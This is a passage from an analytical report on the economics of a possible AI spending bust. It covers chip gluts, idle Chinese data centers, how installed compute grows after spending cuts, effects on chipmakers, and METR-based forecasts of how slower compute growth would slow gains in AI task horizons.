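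Ether fell from about $1,400 in January 2018 to less than $100 that December. Miners stopped buying equipment, and many sold what they had. This left too many of Nvidia's mid-range graphics cards in shops. Nvidia cut its revenue forecast and lost about half of its market value between early October and late December.

The second crash was more complete. Ether had already lost most of its value when, on September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. Other cryptocurrencies were too small to keep the displaced chips in use. Used graphics cards flooded auction sites, and prices of popular models fell by about half over the year. Nvidia took charges of about $1.3 billion in one quarter, mainly because it had more inventory than it expected to sell.

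Demand disappeared faster than any credit squeeze could have removed it, yet the graphics cards kept about half of their price because gamers wanted them. The chips in AI data centers have no comparable group of buyers. An H100 has no port for a monitor, and the most common version fits only into special servers, so few households could use one even if it were free.

CoreWeave, the neocloud whose debts alarmed investors in 2026, began as Atlantic Crypto, which three commodities traders founded in 2017 to mine ether. After the 2018 crash they bought chips cheaply from struggling miners, and in 2019 they renamed the company and began renting out computing power for film effects and machine learning. By early 2022 EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, had used CoreWeave's machines to train GPT-NeoX-20B, then one of the largest language models anyone could download.

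EleutherAI trained its 20-billion-parameter model on A100s, which are data center chips, not on old mining cards. The parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training, take up 40 gigabytes at two bytes each, and many mining cards had 8 gigabytes of memory or less. The slow connections between mining cards also made large training runs impractical. CoreWeave's revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, mostly because it bought new Nvidia chips as demand for AI took off.

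The bust gave CoreWeave a cheap start and experience running thousands of chips, but it supplied few of the chips that later made the company large. Surplus AI chips would be easier to reuse because they could keep doing the work they were designed for.

Cryptocurrency miners' electricity supply turned out to be more useful for AI than most of their hardware. Bitcoin miners use chips that can do nothing except mine. Core Scientific, one of the largest, went bankrupt in December 2022, left bankruptcy in January 2024 and within months signed 12-year contracts to house CoreWeave's chips. Other miners, including Hut 8 and CleanSpark, now build AI data centers. The miners already had land and large grid connections when both became scarce.

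### China's idle AI data centers

China had a glut of AI computing power while most of the world was short of it. In 2022 the government began a program to build data centers in the west of the country, where power is cheap, to serve customers in the east. Local governments competed to host them. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* blames speculation and this competition for leaving many centers idle. Builders could collect construction subsidies without first finding customers, and many had no experience running AI hardware. By October 2024, The Star's *Tech war* reported a glut made worse by mismatched chips.

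Many of the new centers were meant for training, but developers then increasingly needed inference, often close to their users. By early 2025 the rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan a month to 75,000, according to TechSpot. That is about $1.77 an hour for each chip. Part of the fall was worldwide, since H100 rents were falling in the West too.

At $1.77 an hour, an H100 still rented for well above its running cost, yet some owners left their sites idle because operating them would have lost money. They probably had too few customers. 虎嗅网's *中国智算中心GPU利用率不足30%* (2026), a Chinese article from July, describes a center with about a thousand chips that costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run, or about 47 cents an hour per chip. Less than half of its planned equipment was installed, and that equipment was busy less than 30% of the time. If the center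 sold only 15% of its possible hours, each hour sold would have to cover about $3 of running costs. An owner in that position can save money by closing, even when the market rent is $1.77 an hour.

In July 2025 China's state planning agency was reviewing the whole data center sector. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025) describes plans for a national network to sell surplus computing power, with the three state telecom companies working on ways to link the centers. Developing Telecoms reports that more than 100 projects were cancelled in 2024 because they did not make financial sense. The planners have since tightened approval for new large sites and connected about 70% of the country's AI computing power to the network.

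Connected computing power can still go unused. Different makers' chips work poorly together. Computing power is also poorly matched to demand across regions, according to *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱* (郭, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese business press. Eastern China has 56% of the country's AI computing power and about 74% of the demand, while the west has 33% of the computing power and 11% of the demand. 郭 also blames network delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, which matter for self-driving cars but much less for chatbots.

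By the autumn of 2026, centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips were nearly full and had sold their planned capacity in advance, while most centers with lesser-known chips stood idle. 郭 reports that some advanced chips were worth 70% of their original price after five years. US export controls keep newer chips scarce in China, so owners elsewhere would probably get less in a glut. But the difference in demand suggests that old chips keep their value when customers already have software that runs on them.

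Computing centers also need skilled staff. *算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), in the state newspaper 经济日报, describes a center that was barely used until the chipmaker's engineers tuned its systems, after which its use rose above 80%. The article recommends that governments subsidize users instead of builders and require signed customers before construction starts. It also reports that a leading Chinese developer had stopped taking new subscribers because it was running out of capacity.

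The share of China's computing power that is idle is less clear than headlines suggest. Both Chinese commentaries put the share in use at 36.8%, based on about 1.4 billion chip-hours used out of 3.8 billion available in 2025. That figure doesn't show whether use has risen since. The 3.8 billion hours are also equivalent to only about 430,000 chips running all year, which seems too few to include all the chips that China's largest technology companies own.

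Other estimates measure different things. A Tencent manager gets 30% by multiplying the speed at which chips run, about 60% of their rated speed, by the share of capacity that customers use, about half. The 30% therefore reflects poor tuning as well as a lack of customers. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) lists five such measures, from the share of racks with equipment in them to the share of computing power that earns money. 郭 compares China's 36.8% with an expected 1% vacancy rate in North America, but the North American figure counts only space without a tenant, and tenants' chips may be idle too.

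The better evidence of recovery is that Chinese companies are building again. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, find high vacancy across the country's data centers but say that new AI sites fill very fast. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on long-lived assets in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports that speakers at a Shanghai conference in November were still complaining of surplus and shortage at the same time. One cause they gave is that customers compete for chips at busy hours and leave them idle at others, with no lower off-peak price to attract users.

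### Are AI data centers like railways?

Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions at University College London, thinks the comparison between AI data centers and railways fails. In her view, infrastructure is what opens up markets. Railways, the telegraph and the internet let businesses reach new customers, and a bubble helps because it pays for a complete network before any single part can make a profit. AI data centers make a product and deliver it over the existing internet, so she compares them to very expensive steel plants or hydroelectric plants.

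This distinction matters for owners because a new railway line can bring passengers to the older lines it joins, while a new data center mostly competes with existing ones. In a glut, each additional data center pushes rents down further. The distinction matters less for users, who can still buy cheap output from a bankrupt steel plant under a new owner. Production plant isn't always short-lived, since a hydroelectric plant can run for a century.

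Greenstein's doubts are about the hardware. He expects some AI data centers to have a useful life of only three to five years and sees few other uses for them. He accepts that markets often find new uses for old buildings, such as a Chicago plant that once printed telephone directories and now houses a data center. But that plant is in a large city, and he finds it much harder to imagine what would replace a data center in rural Louisiana.

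Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, is more hopeful and says the data centers will certainly be worth something to someone in the longer term. She is probably right, but this is a weak claim, since the building and power connection would keep some value even if the chips had none. She and Greenstein could agree on it and still disagree about how much anyone would pay. O'Mara is less hopeful about the economy. The way AI companies invest in one another reminds her of the American railroad boom before the financial panic of 1873 and a worldwide depression.

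Odlyzko does not like the comparison with railways either. He told Harford in late 2025 that people at least understood what railways were for, which he doubted was true of generative AI. His objection has weakened since then, because businesses now pay much more for AI. It would become stronger again if many of them stopped paying.

### What carries over to chips that age

In all four cases, working equipment kept running for as long as somebody could earn more than it cost to run, although some owners lost nearly everything. That should hold for AI chips too. What does not carry over is the long wait that paid off for fiber. Suppose that supply is s times demand, that demand grows by a factor of g each year, and that nobody adds any capacity. The surplus then lasts

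ln s ÷ ln g years.

| Yearly growth in demand | Supply is twice demand | Supply is ten times demand |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 10.3 years |

A fiber owner could survive any of these waits if lenders were patient. A chip that lasts about six years could outlast a twofold surplus, but it would lose value every month. If rents on old chips fell by 18% a year even without a glut, as A100 rents have, a chip would earn 55% of its original rent after a three-year wait. A tenfold surplus would outlast most of the chips unless demand kept growing very fast, and a recovery that took ten years, as the railways' did, would come too late for them.

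The comparison works better for a credit squeeze, in which finished chips still have customers and the problem is unfinished sites. The railways are somewhat reassuring here, because investors who had lost faith still paid to complete most of the lines under construction. But those lines would last for generations, whereas a lender who pays to finish a data center gets chips that need replacing in about six years.

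Surplus chips may also do less for newcomers than surplus fiber did. Old fiber bought in 2005 was much the same as newly laid cable, but a company that buys old chips competes against companies with newer, more efficient ones. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University makes this argument in *When it all comes crashing down*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and concludes that cheap three-year-old chips would not let newcomers challenge the largest technology companies, even if many were available. His argument depends on those companies continuing to buy new chips, which a bust might stop.

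Users could gain even if every investor lost. Harford cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, with nearly all of the rest going to consumers. But Nordhaus was estimating the value of ideas, which don't wear out. Software and methods developed during the AI boom would also last, while the benefit of cheap computing power would shrink as the chips aged.

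Power plants and power lines would outlast everything else an AI bust left behind. US utilities expect to invest about $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030, partly for data centers. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School thinks that much of the local equipment would be unnecessary if many data centers closed, though other customers could use new power plants and long-distance lines. Someone would still have to pay for the idle equipment. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for very large electricity users, and some utilities want exit fees from data centers that close early. Without such rules, households could end up paying for power lines that data centers no longer need.

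## How much computing power would there be after spending was cut?

A bust would reduce the number of new AI chips installed each year, but the chips already installed would remain. Most of those are only a year or two old, so the world would keep nearly all of the boom's computing power for several years and would probably keep adding to it even after a deep cut in spending.

### How much there is now

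Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, measures compute in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number an H100 can perform, so one of Google's seventh-generation AI chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. These speeds come from specification sheets, and chips rarely reach them in use. Chip companies also don't publish exact sales. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, true sales of most chips could be about 1.5 times higher or lower than its central estimate.

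Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. Chips take time to install, so only about 16 million of those would have been running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

Growth has slowed since then. Quarterly purchases of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If purchases keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too, so the tripling of 2025 could not have lasted even without a bust. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. At that pace, the 20 million of December 2025 would become about 52 million by the end of 2026.

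Li's larger figure, 4.6-fold, is for running AI agents. How fast a chip writes each token of an answer often depends more on how fast it can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate, and memory speed has improved faster than calculation speed. H100-equivalents therefore understate how useful the newest chips are for inference.

### What a cut does to growth

Suppose the world's computing power grows from 100 units to 300 in a year, as in 2025, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power the next year. Epoch AI's historical figure is about 1.3, but sellers would probably cut prices in a slump, and Nvidia's profit margins leave it room to do so. If companies halve their spending on chips that next year, they add 200 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 140 units, bringing the total to 440.

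| Chip spending in the next year | New units | Stock at the end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 2.14-fold | 600 | 900 | 3.00-fold |
| Rises 37% | 384 | 684 | 2.28-fold |
| Stays the same | 280 | 580 | 1.93-fold |
| Halves | 140 | 440 | 1.47-fold |
| Falls by 80% | 56 | 356 | 1.19-fold |

In the top row, the stock of computing power keeps tripling. The second row shows roughly what would happen if spending by the four largest buyers reached a trillion dollars in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, and other buyers' spending grew at the same rate.

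Even after an 80% cut in spending, the stock of computing power would grow by almost a fifth. But a long slump would leave it much smaller than on the old trend. If spending stayed at half its peak, the stock would take three years to reach 900 units instead of one. If spending stayed 80% below its peak, it would take five or six years.

After the first year or so, though, the old trend is an unfair comparison, because a bust is responsible only for the loss of growth that somebody could have paid for. To keep tripling the stock of computing power, companies would have to raise their chip spending 2.14-fold every year. If the four largest spenders raised their whole budget that fast from $730 billion, they would be spending more than $7 trillion in the third year, over a fifth of US output.

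These calculations also leave out chips that wear out. The effect is small at first, because the stock has grown so fast that few chips are old. It is largest about six years after the peak, when the 200 units bought in the last year of the boom would wear out. Even then, if chips had kept improving at the same rate, the stock would shrink only if spending had stayed about 87% below its peak. The stock would be more likely to shrink if chips stopped improving.

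If demand fell short, the computing power in use could shrink while the installed stock grew, though owners could switch idle chips back on if rental prices recovered.

### Why a cut takes time to bite

Some chips are always waiting to be installed, so computing power would keep growing for a while after sales stopped. If companies had stopped selling AI chips on the last day of 2025, the computing power in operation would still have grown by a quarter as owners connected chips they had already bought, or by two thirds if installation takes six months. CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving chips and earning rent from them, and it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year, so the growth after a halt in sales may now be smaller.

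If orders already placed kept chip spending level for six months before it halved, 210 units would arrive in the first year instead of 140, and the stock would grow 1.7-fold.

Buildings and factories take much longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a developer must wait for computing power at different levels of spending.

| What limits the developer | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
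| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concluded that growth would soon slow, because investors would want to see returns from one round of building before paying for the next, and each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to that wait. So far investors have been bolder than Epoch AI expected. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025.

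Long lead times also make a build-out slow to stop. The large sites that Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), so many sites started in 2026 would open in 2027 or 2028. Seven of the biggest should reach full size between October 2027 and April 2028, according to Epoch AI's mid-2026 list. Together they would hold about 16 million H100-equivalents, as much as the world had running at the end of 2025. Some of the dates look early. For example, the list has Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana holding 3.7 million by January 2028, but Meta's lease there starts in 2029.

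Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls this growth "baked in" by past investment. A reader had argued that a burst bubble would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on exponentially growing investment. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but he thought the effects might take a couple of years to appear, and new advances might have revived investment by then. The reader partly changed their mind.

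Todd's two years are about right for buildings but too long for chips. When companies cut chip orders, deliveries fall within about half a year. New sites would keep opening but with fewer chips in them, so growth in computing power would slow noticeably in the first year.

### When lenders cause the cut

A partly built data center is sure to be finished only if its builder already has the money. Chips make up most of the cost and arrive last, so a builder that has put up the walls and connected the power may still have to raise most of the money. A credit squeeze could therefore stop a site that looks nearly complete from the air. QTS, which borrowed much less in November than it had hoped to, owns the second largest of the seven sites, in Cedar Rapids.

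Signed contracts only partly protect against spending cuts. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, but Cape Fear Advisors notes that either company can cancel.

Spending would fall less because some companies could pay with their own cash. As a group, the four largest spenders could have paid for their building in the year to September 2026 without borrowing. If bond markets closed to them, they could probably keep spending at about the same level but not raise it much. Todd now finds it less plausible that a stock market crash would barely affect investment, since debt pays for more of the building. He once thought this might happen because the hyperscalers' revenue holds up well in recessions.

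The five largest hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they also do 71% of the buying and keep spending the same amount while every other buyer stops, about 199 new units would arrive and the stock would still grow 1.66-fold. This scenario is optimistic about Oracle, which depends heavily on debt, and pessimistic about the smaller buyers, some of which have cash.

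A demand shortfall could cut purchases further, because even a rich company has little reason to buy chips that it can't rent out. But developers' long contracts might delay that cut.

Recovery would also differ. After a credit squeeze, owners of empty buildings with power could fill them with chips within about half a year of finding the money. Owners recovering from a shortfall would first have to put their idle chips to use, and by then many builders would have given up their sites and their places in the grid-connection queue.

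### How much could go into one training run

A developer can train a larger model without new chips by moving compute from other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the compute that five developers had at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | 11% |
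| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million | 4% |

OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes experiments and training. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments, not final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute.

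That leaves some room, but a developer can use it only once. Suppose a developer puts a fifth of its compute into final training runs and wants to keep tripling that amount each year. If spending is halved, those runs would need 41% of its total compute after one year and 85% after two. If spending is cut by 80%, they would need 51% after one year and more than the total after two. Shifting compute between uses could therefore hide a cut for about a year.

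How easily a developer could move chips to training would depend on why spending was cut. If demand fell short, chips that used to answer customers would stand idle, so a developer could move them to training without losing much revenue. If credit tightened, customers would still want those chips, and a developer short of cash would probably protect its sales and cut research first. Something similar has already happened during the computing shortage. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as the number of developers using its coding assistant each week reached four million, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

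A developer could also take a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the compute running at the end of 2025, so in principle their compute could grow for years even if the world's total barely changed. The extra compute would be cheap to rent in a shortfall and expensive in a squeeze.

Nobody could use the whole stock of chips to train one model. Chips that train a model together exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to keep them in one place. The largest site in mid-2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, was due to hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, perhaps 3% of the world's total. Training can be split between data centers, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra model, but they need very fast links and special software. If the planned sites open on time and receive their chips, the largest will have more than three times the computing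 power of Colossus 2 by early 2028.

Chips of different generations also work poorly together in one training run, because the fast ones wait for the slow ones unless engineers divide the work unevenly. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, the newest in wide use at the end of 2025, made up only about 40% of the world's computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Anthropic rents chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, each with its own software. A developer can avoid much of this problem by using its older chips for experiments and inference and keeping the newest for training.

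Separate ownership is probably harder to overcome. About half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business, which has contracted much of it to customers, and Meta has used about half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users. The supply is also divided between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, and US export rules make it hard for Chinese developers to rent computing power elsewhere.

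### What would happen to the chip factories

Chip sales depend on how fast the stock of computing power grows, so a slowdown affects chip factories more than data centers. In the earlier example, 200 of the 300 units in the stock were new. If customers wanted 50% more computing power the next year, they would need 150 new units. At 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, those would cost about as much as 107 units did the year before. Spending on chips would fall by 46% even though the use of AI was still growing fast.

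The first cancellations might not reduce production, because other buyers have been waiting. *Now, compute is revenue* (Kelly, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia's data center revenue had risen 117% in a year and that supply was still a worry. But Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, according to Epoch AI, so if they halved their orders, Nvidia would lose about a quarter of that revenue.

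TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, also makes chips for phones and computers. AI chips bring in about a third of its revenue (Morgan, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, 2026), so halving AI orders would cut its revenue by about a sixth. It could switch some of the idle lines to phone and computer chips, unless phone and computer makers already had enough.

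Memory makers would face a similar choice. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. They could switch some production back to ordinary memory, which would make phones and computers cheaper but reduce their own profits. Or they could cut output and investment, as memory makers did when phone and computer sales slumped in 2022 and 2023.

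Those investment cuts could make a recovery slow. If spending on AI returned after two years, existing factories could probably go back to their old output within months, provided their owners had kept the machines and skilled staff. Raising output further would take about two years, because the Dutch company ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its chipmaking machines, and engineers then have to install them and reduce the number of faulty chips. If TSMC chose not to start a new factory in 2027, it would lack that factory's output in 2031 or 2032. Chipmakers that had lost money on cancelled orders might also ask AI developers to pay in advance, which would be hard for developers just regaining their investors' trust.

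A credit squeeze would probably do less of this damage, because a chipmaker that could see unmet demand would have a reason to keep expanding. Factories planned during the boom would also help. One planned in 2025 would open in about 2029 or 2030 unless its owner stopped work on it, and could supply chips if orders were recovering by then.

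## Would slower growth in computing power cap what AI can do?

After a deep cut in spending, the world's AI compute would probably keep growing, but much more slowly than in 2025. Whether AI progress would slow as much depends on how much of it has come from adding compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

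### How long a task can AI do?

The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which its success rate is 50%.

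A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the two hours measure the task's difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, two hours is how long the task would take a new hire who doesn't know the project. An experienced employee would probably be quicker.

From 2019 to early 2025, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

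The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed the easier range by early 2025, so it can't explain the fast progress since then.

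Horizons on real work seem to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A "one-month task" below therefore means a month of well-defined work with a checkable answer, and few jobs consist of such work.

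### Two equations

Whitfill and colleagues start with an equation for the time horizon, Y:

Y = F(A × C)

C is the compute used to train the model, and A measures how good the training methods are. If A doubles, a training run achieves what previously took twice the compute. F can be any smooth function.

Their other equation describes how fast methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much faster methods improve when researchers run more experiments. The exponent β is above zero, which means ideas get harder to find, so each further 10% improvement takes more experiments than the one before. The equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that the compute available to test ideas, not the number of researchers, limits how fast methods improve.

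Together the equations imply that methods can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if experiments grow fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. This happens when A grows λ ÷ β times as fast as E. The result is

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ ÷ β) × growth of E).

Growth here means the yearly change in the natural logarithm, so a tripling counts as 1.10 and a 1.47-fold rise as 0.39. The number γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when A × C rises by 1%. If training and experiments both grow as fast as research compute as a whole, this becomes

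growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute.

Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. If the model is right, γ must also be constant, and the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of research compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ ÷ β to be about 0.95. With these values, the horizon doubles about every seven months if research compute grows fourfold a year, which matches the record up to 2025. The values also imply that better methods contribute nearly half of the progress. But methods improve because experiments grow, so a bust would slow that part of the progress too.

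Two steady trends don't prove that one causes the other, since much else in the industry was also growing steadily, including OpenAI's staff, which grew about 1.6-fold a year. When Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the equation for methods and let their number keep growing, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Human researchers therefore make little difference to the forecast, though AI researchers might make a much larger one.

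### The test on Llama and Qwen

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models in several sizes using nearly the same methods, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 2.5. Within each family, A is therefore fixed and only C varies. If γ is constant, plotting the horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

Benchmark performance roughly tracks computing power over about a ten-thousandfold range. Whitfill and colleagues allowed each model family a different starting level on each benchmark, and a single slope then explained 91% of the remaining variation among 30 data points. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which uses compute inefficiently on the larger sizes. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

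Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive. It covers only two families, and they estimated many of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. The line also flattens a little at the top. A curved line fitted slightly better and lengthened the forecast delays, because each further gain then took more compute. With the curve, slower compute growth delayed a one-week horizon by seven years, compared with two years for the straight line.

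A bigger limitation is that the test doesn't cover the second equation. It compares models that share the same methods, so it can show how much training compute matters but not whether experiments drive improvements in methods. The claim that a bust would slow those improvements in proportion rests on the economic theory and the historical trends.

### From slower compute to slower AI

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend implied. Harder milestones are delayed more because most of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

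The dates are already out of date, since they start from a seven-month doubling time. But the proportions can still be used to estimate what a bust would do. In the example in which the world's stock of compute had been tripling, halving chip spending cut its growth to 1.47-fold a year and an 80% cut reduced it to 1.19-fold. Suppose that research compute follows the stock. The new doubling time is then

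3.6 months × ln 3 ÷ ln (new yearly growth),

which gives about 10 months after the halving and about 23 months after the 80% cut.

The estimates depend on how fast research compute was growing before the bust. If it had been growing fivefold a year, the same cuts would lengthen the doubling time to about 15 and 33 months. But a developer could offset a cut for about a year by moving chips from other work into research.

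### What happens if compute stops growing

In the equations behind the proportional rule, AI keeps improving for a long time after compute stops growing, because developers can still run experiments that improve their methods. The rule seems to imply otherwise because it describes only where growth eventually settles.

If β is 1 and the amount of experimenting stays the same, methods improve by the same amount each year. If they went from 1 to 2 in the first year, they would reach 3 in the second and 4 in the third, which is growth of 100%, then 50%, then 33%. Ability would keep rising without a fixed limit, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

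The table applies this to the present pace, with β at 1 and λ at 0.95, consistent with the ratio that Whitfill and colleagues use. It assumes that research compute had been tripling and then grows at the rate shown. A month of work is about 170 hours, so a model that starts at 27 hours needs just over two and a half doublings to reach a month.

| Yearly growth in research compute | Doubling time in the first year | Doubling time in the long run | Time to a one-month horizon |
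|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 10 months |
| 1.47-fold | 6 months | 10 months | 18 months |
| 1.19-fold | 8 months | 23 months | 27 months |
| None | 11 months | keeps lengthening | 52 months |

So the 10 and 23 months are too pessimistic for the first years of a bust. Even if research compute stopped growing, models would reach one-month tasks in a little over four years, about three and a half years late. A short bust might delay progress by only months. But if ideas get harder to find faster than this β implies, progress on existing compute would fade sooner.

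### Did compute grow fast enough to explain the faster progress?

The shorter doubling time lets us test the model on data from after its publication. The horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, so its exponential growth rate nearly doubled. Under the model, the growth rate of research compute should have nearly doubled as well. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. That would have to rise to about 18-fold a year to explain a 3.6-month doubling time.

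Nothing like that seems to have happened. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year, Anthropic's compute has grown about fivefold a year and OpenAI's about fourfold. These totals include inference, and either company may have moved some of that compute into research, but such a shift is unlikely to close so large a gap.

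The measure itself may be part of the explanation. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. The November figure of 3.6 months, based on another set of tasks, is close to the older estimate. But all three estimates are far shorter than seven months.

Developers may also have found a more productive way to use compute. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and training reinforces whatever worked, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's tasks are mostly ones a computer can check. Whitfill and colleagues treat all training compute as alike, so their model would not capture a gain from changing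 how developers use it. Such a gain would probably shrink once reinforcement learning took up much of the compute budget.

Forecasts of AI progress in a bust depend on how much of today's pace would continue despite the spending cuts. If compute explained only half of that pace and the other half continued regardless, the long-run doubling time would be about 5 months after spending halved and about 6 months after an 80% cut, instead of 10 and 23 months.

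### When AI systems do the research

AI itself is the most important candidate for that other half. Whitfill and colleagues assume that more or better researchers cannot speed up progress, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips. They warn that their forecasts would stop applying if one began.

Between August and October 2026, a METR team investigated whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other developers' models. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and it tentatively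 credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone are consistent with a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the faster pace becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

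Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be to double the overall pace of AI progress. Because AI ability depends on training compute as well as methods, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and labor matter equally, labor must then become four to nine times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, settles on about ten times because ideas are also getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

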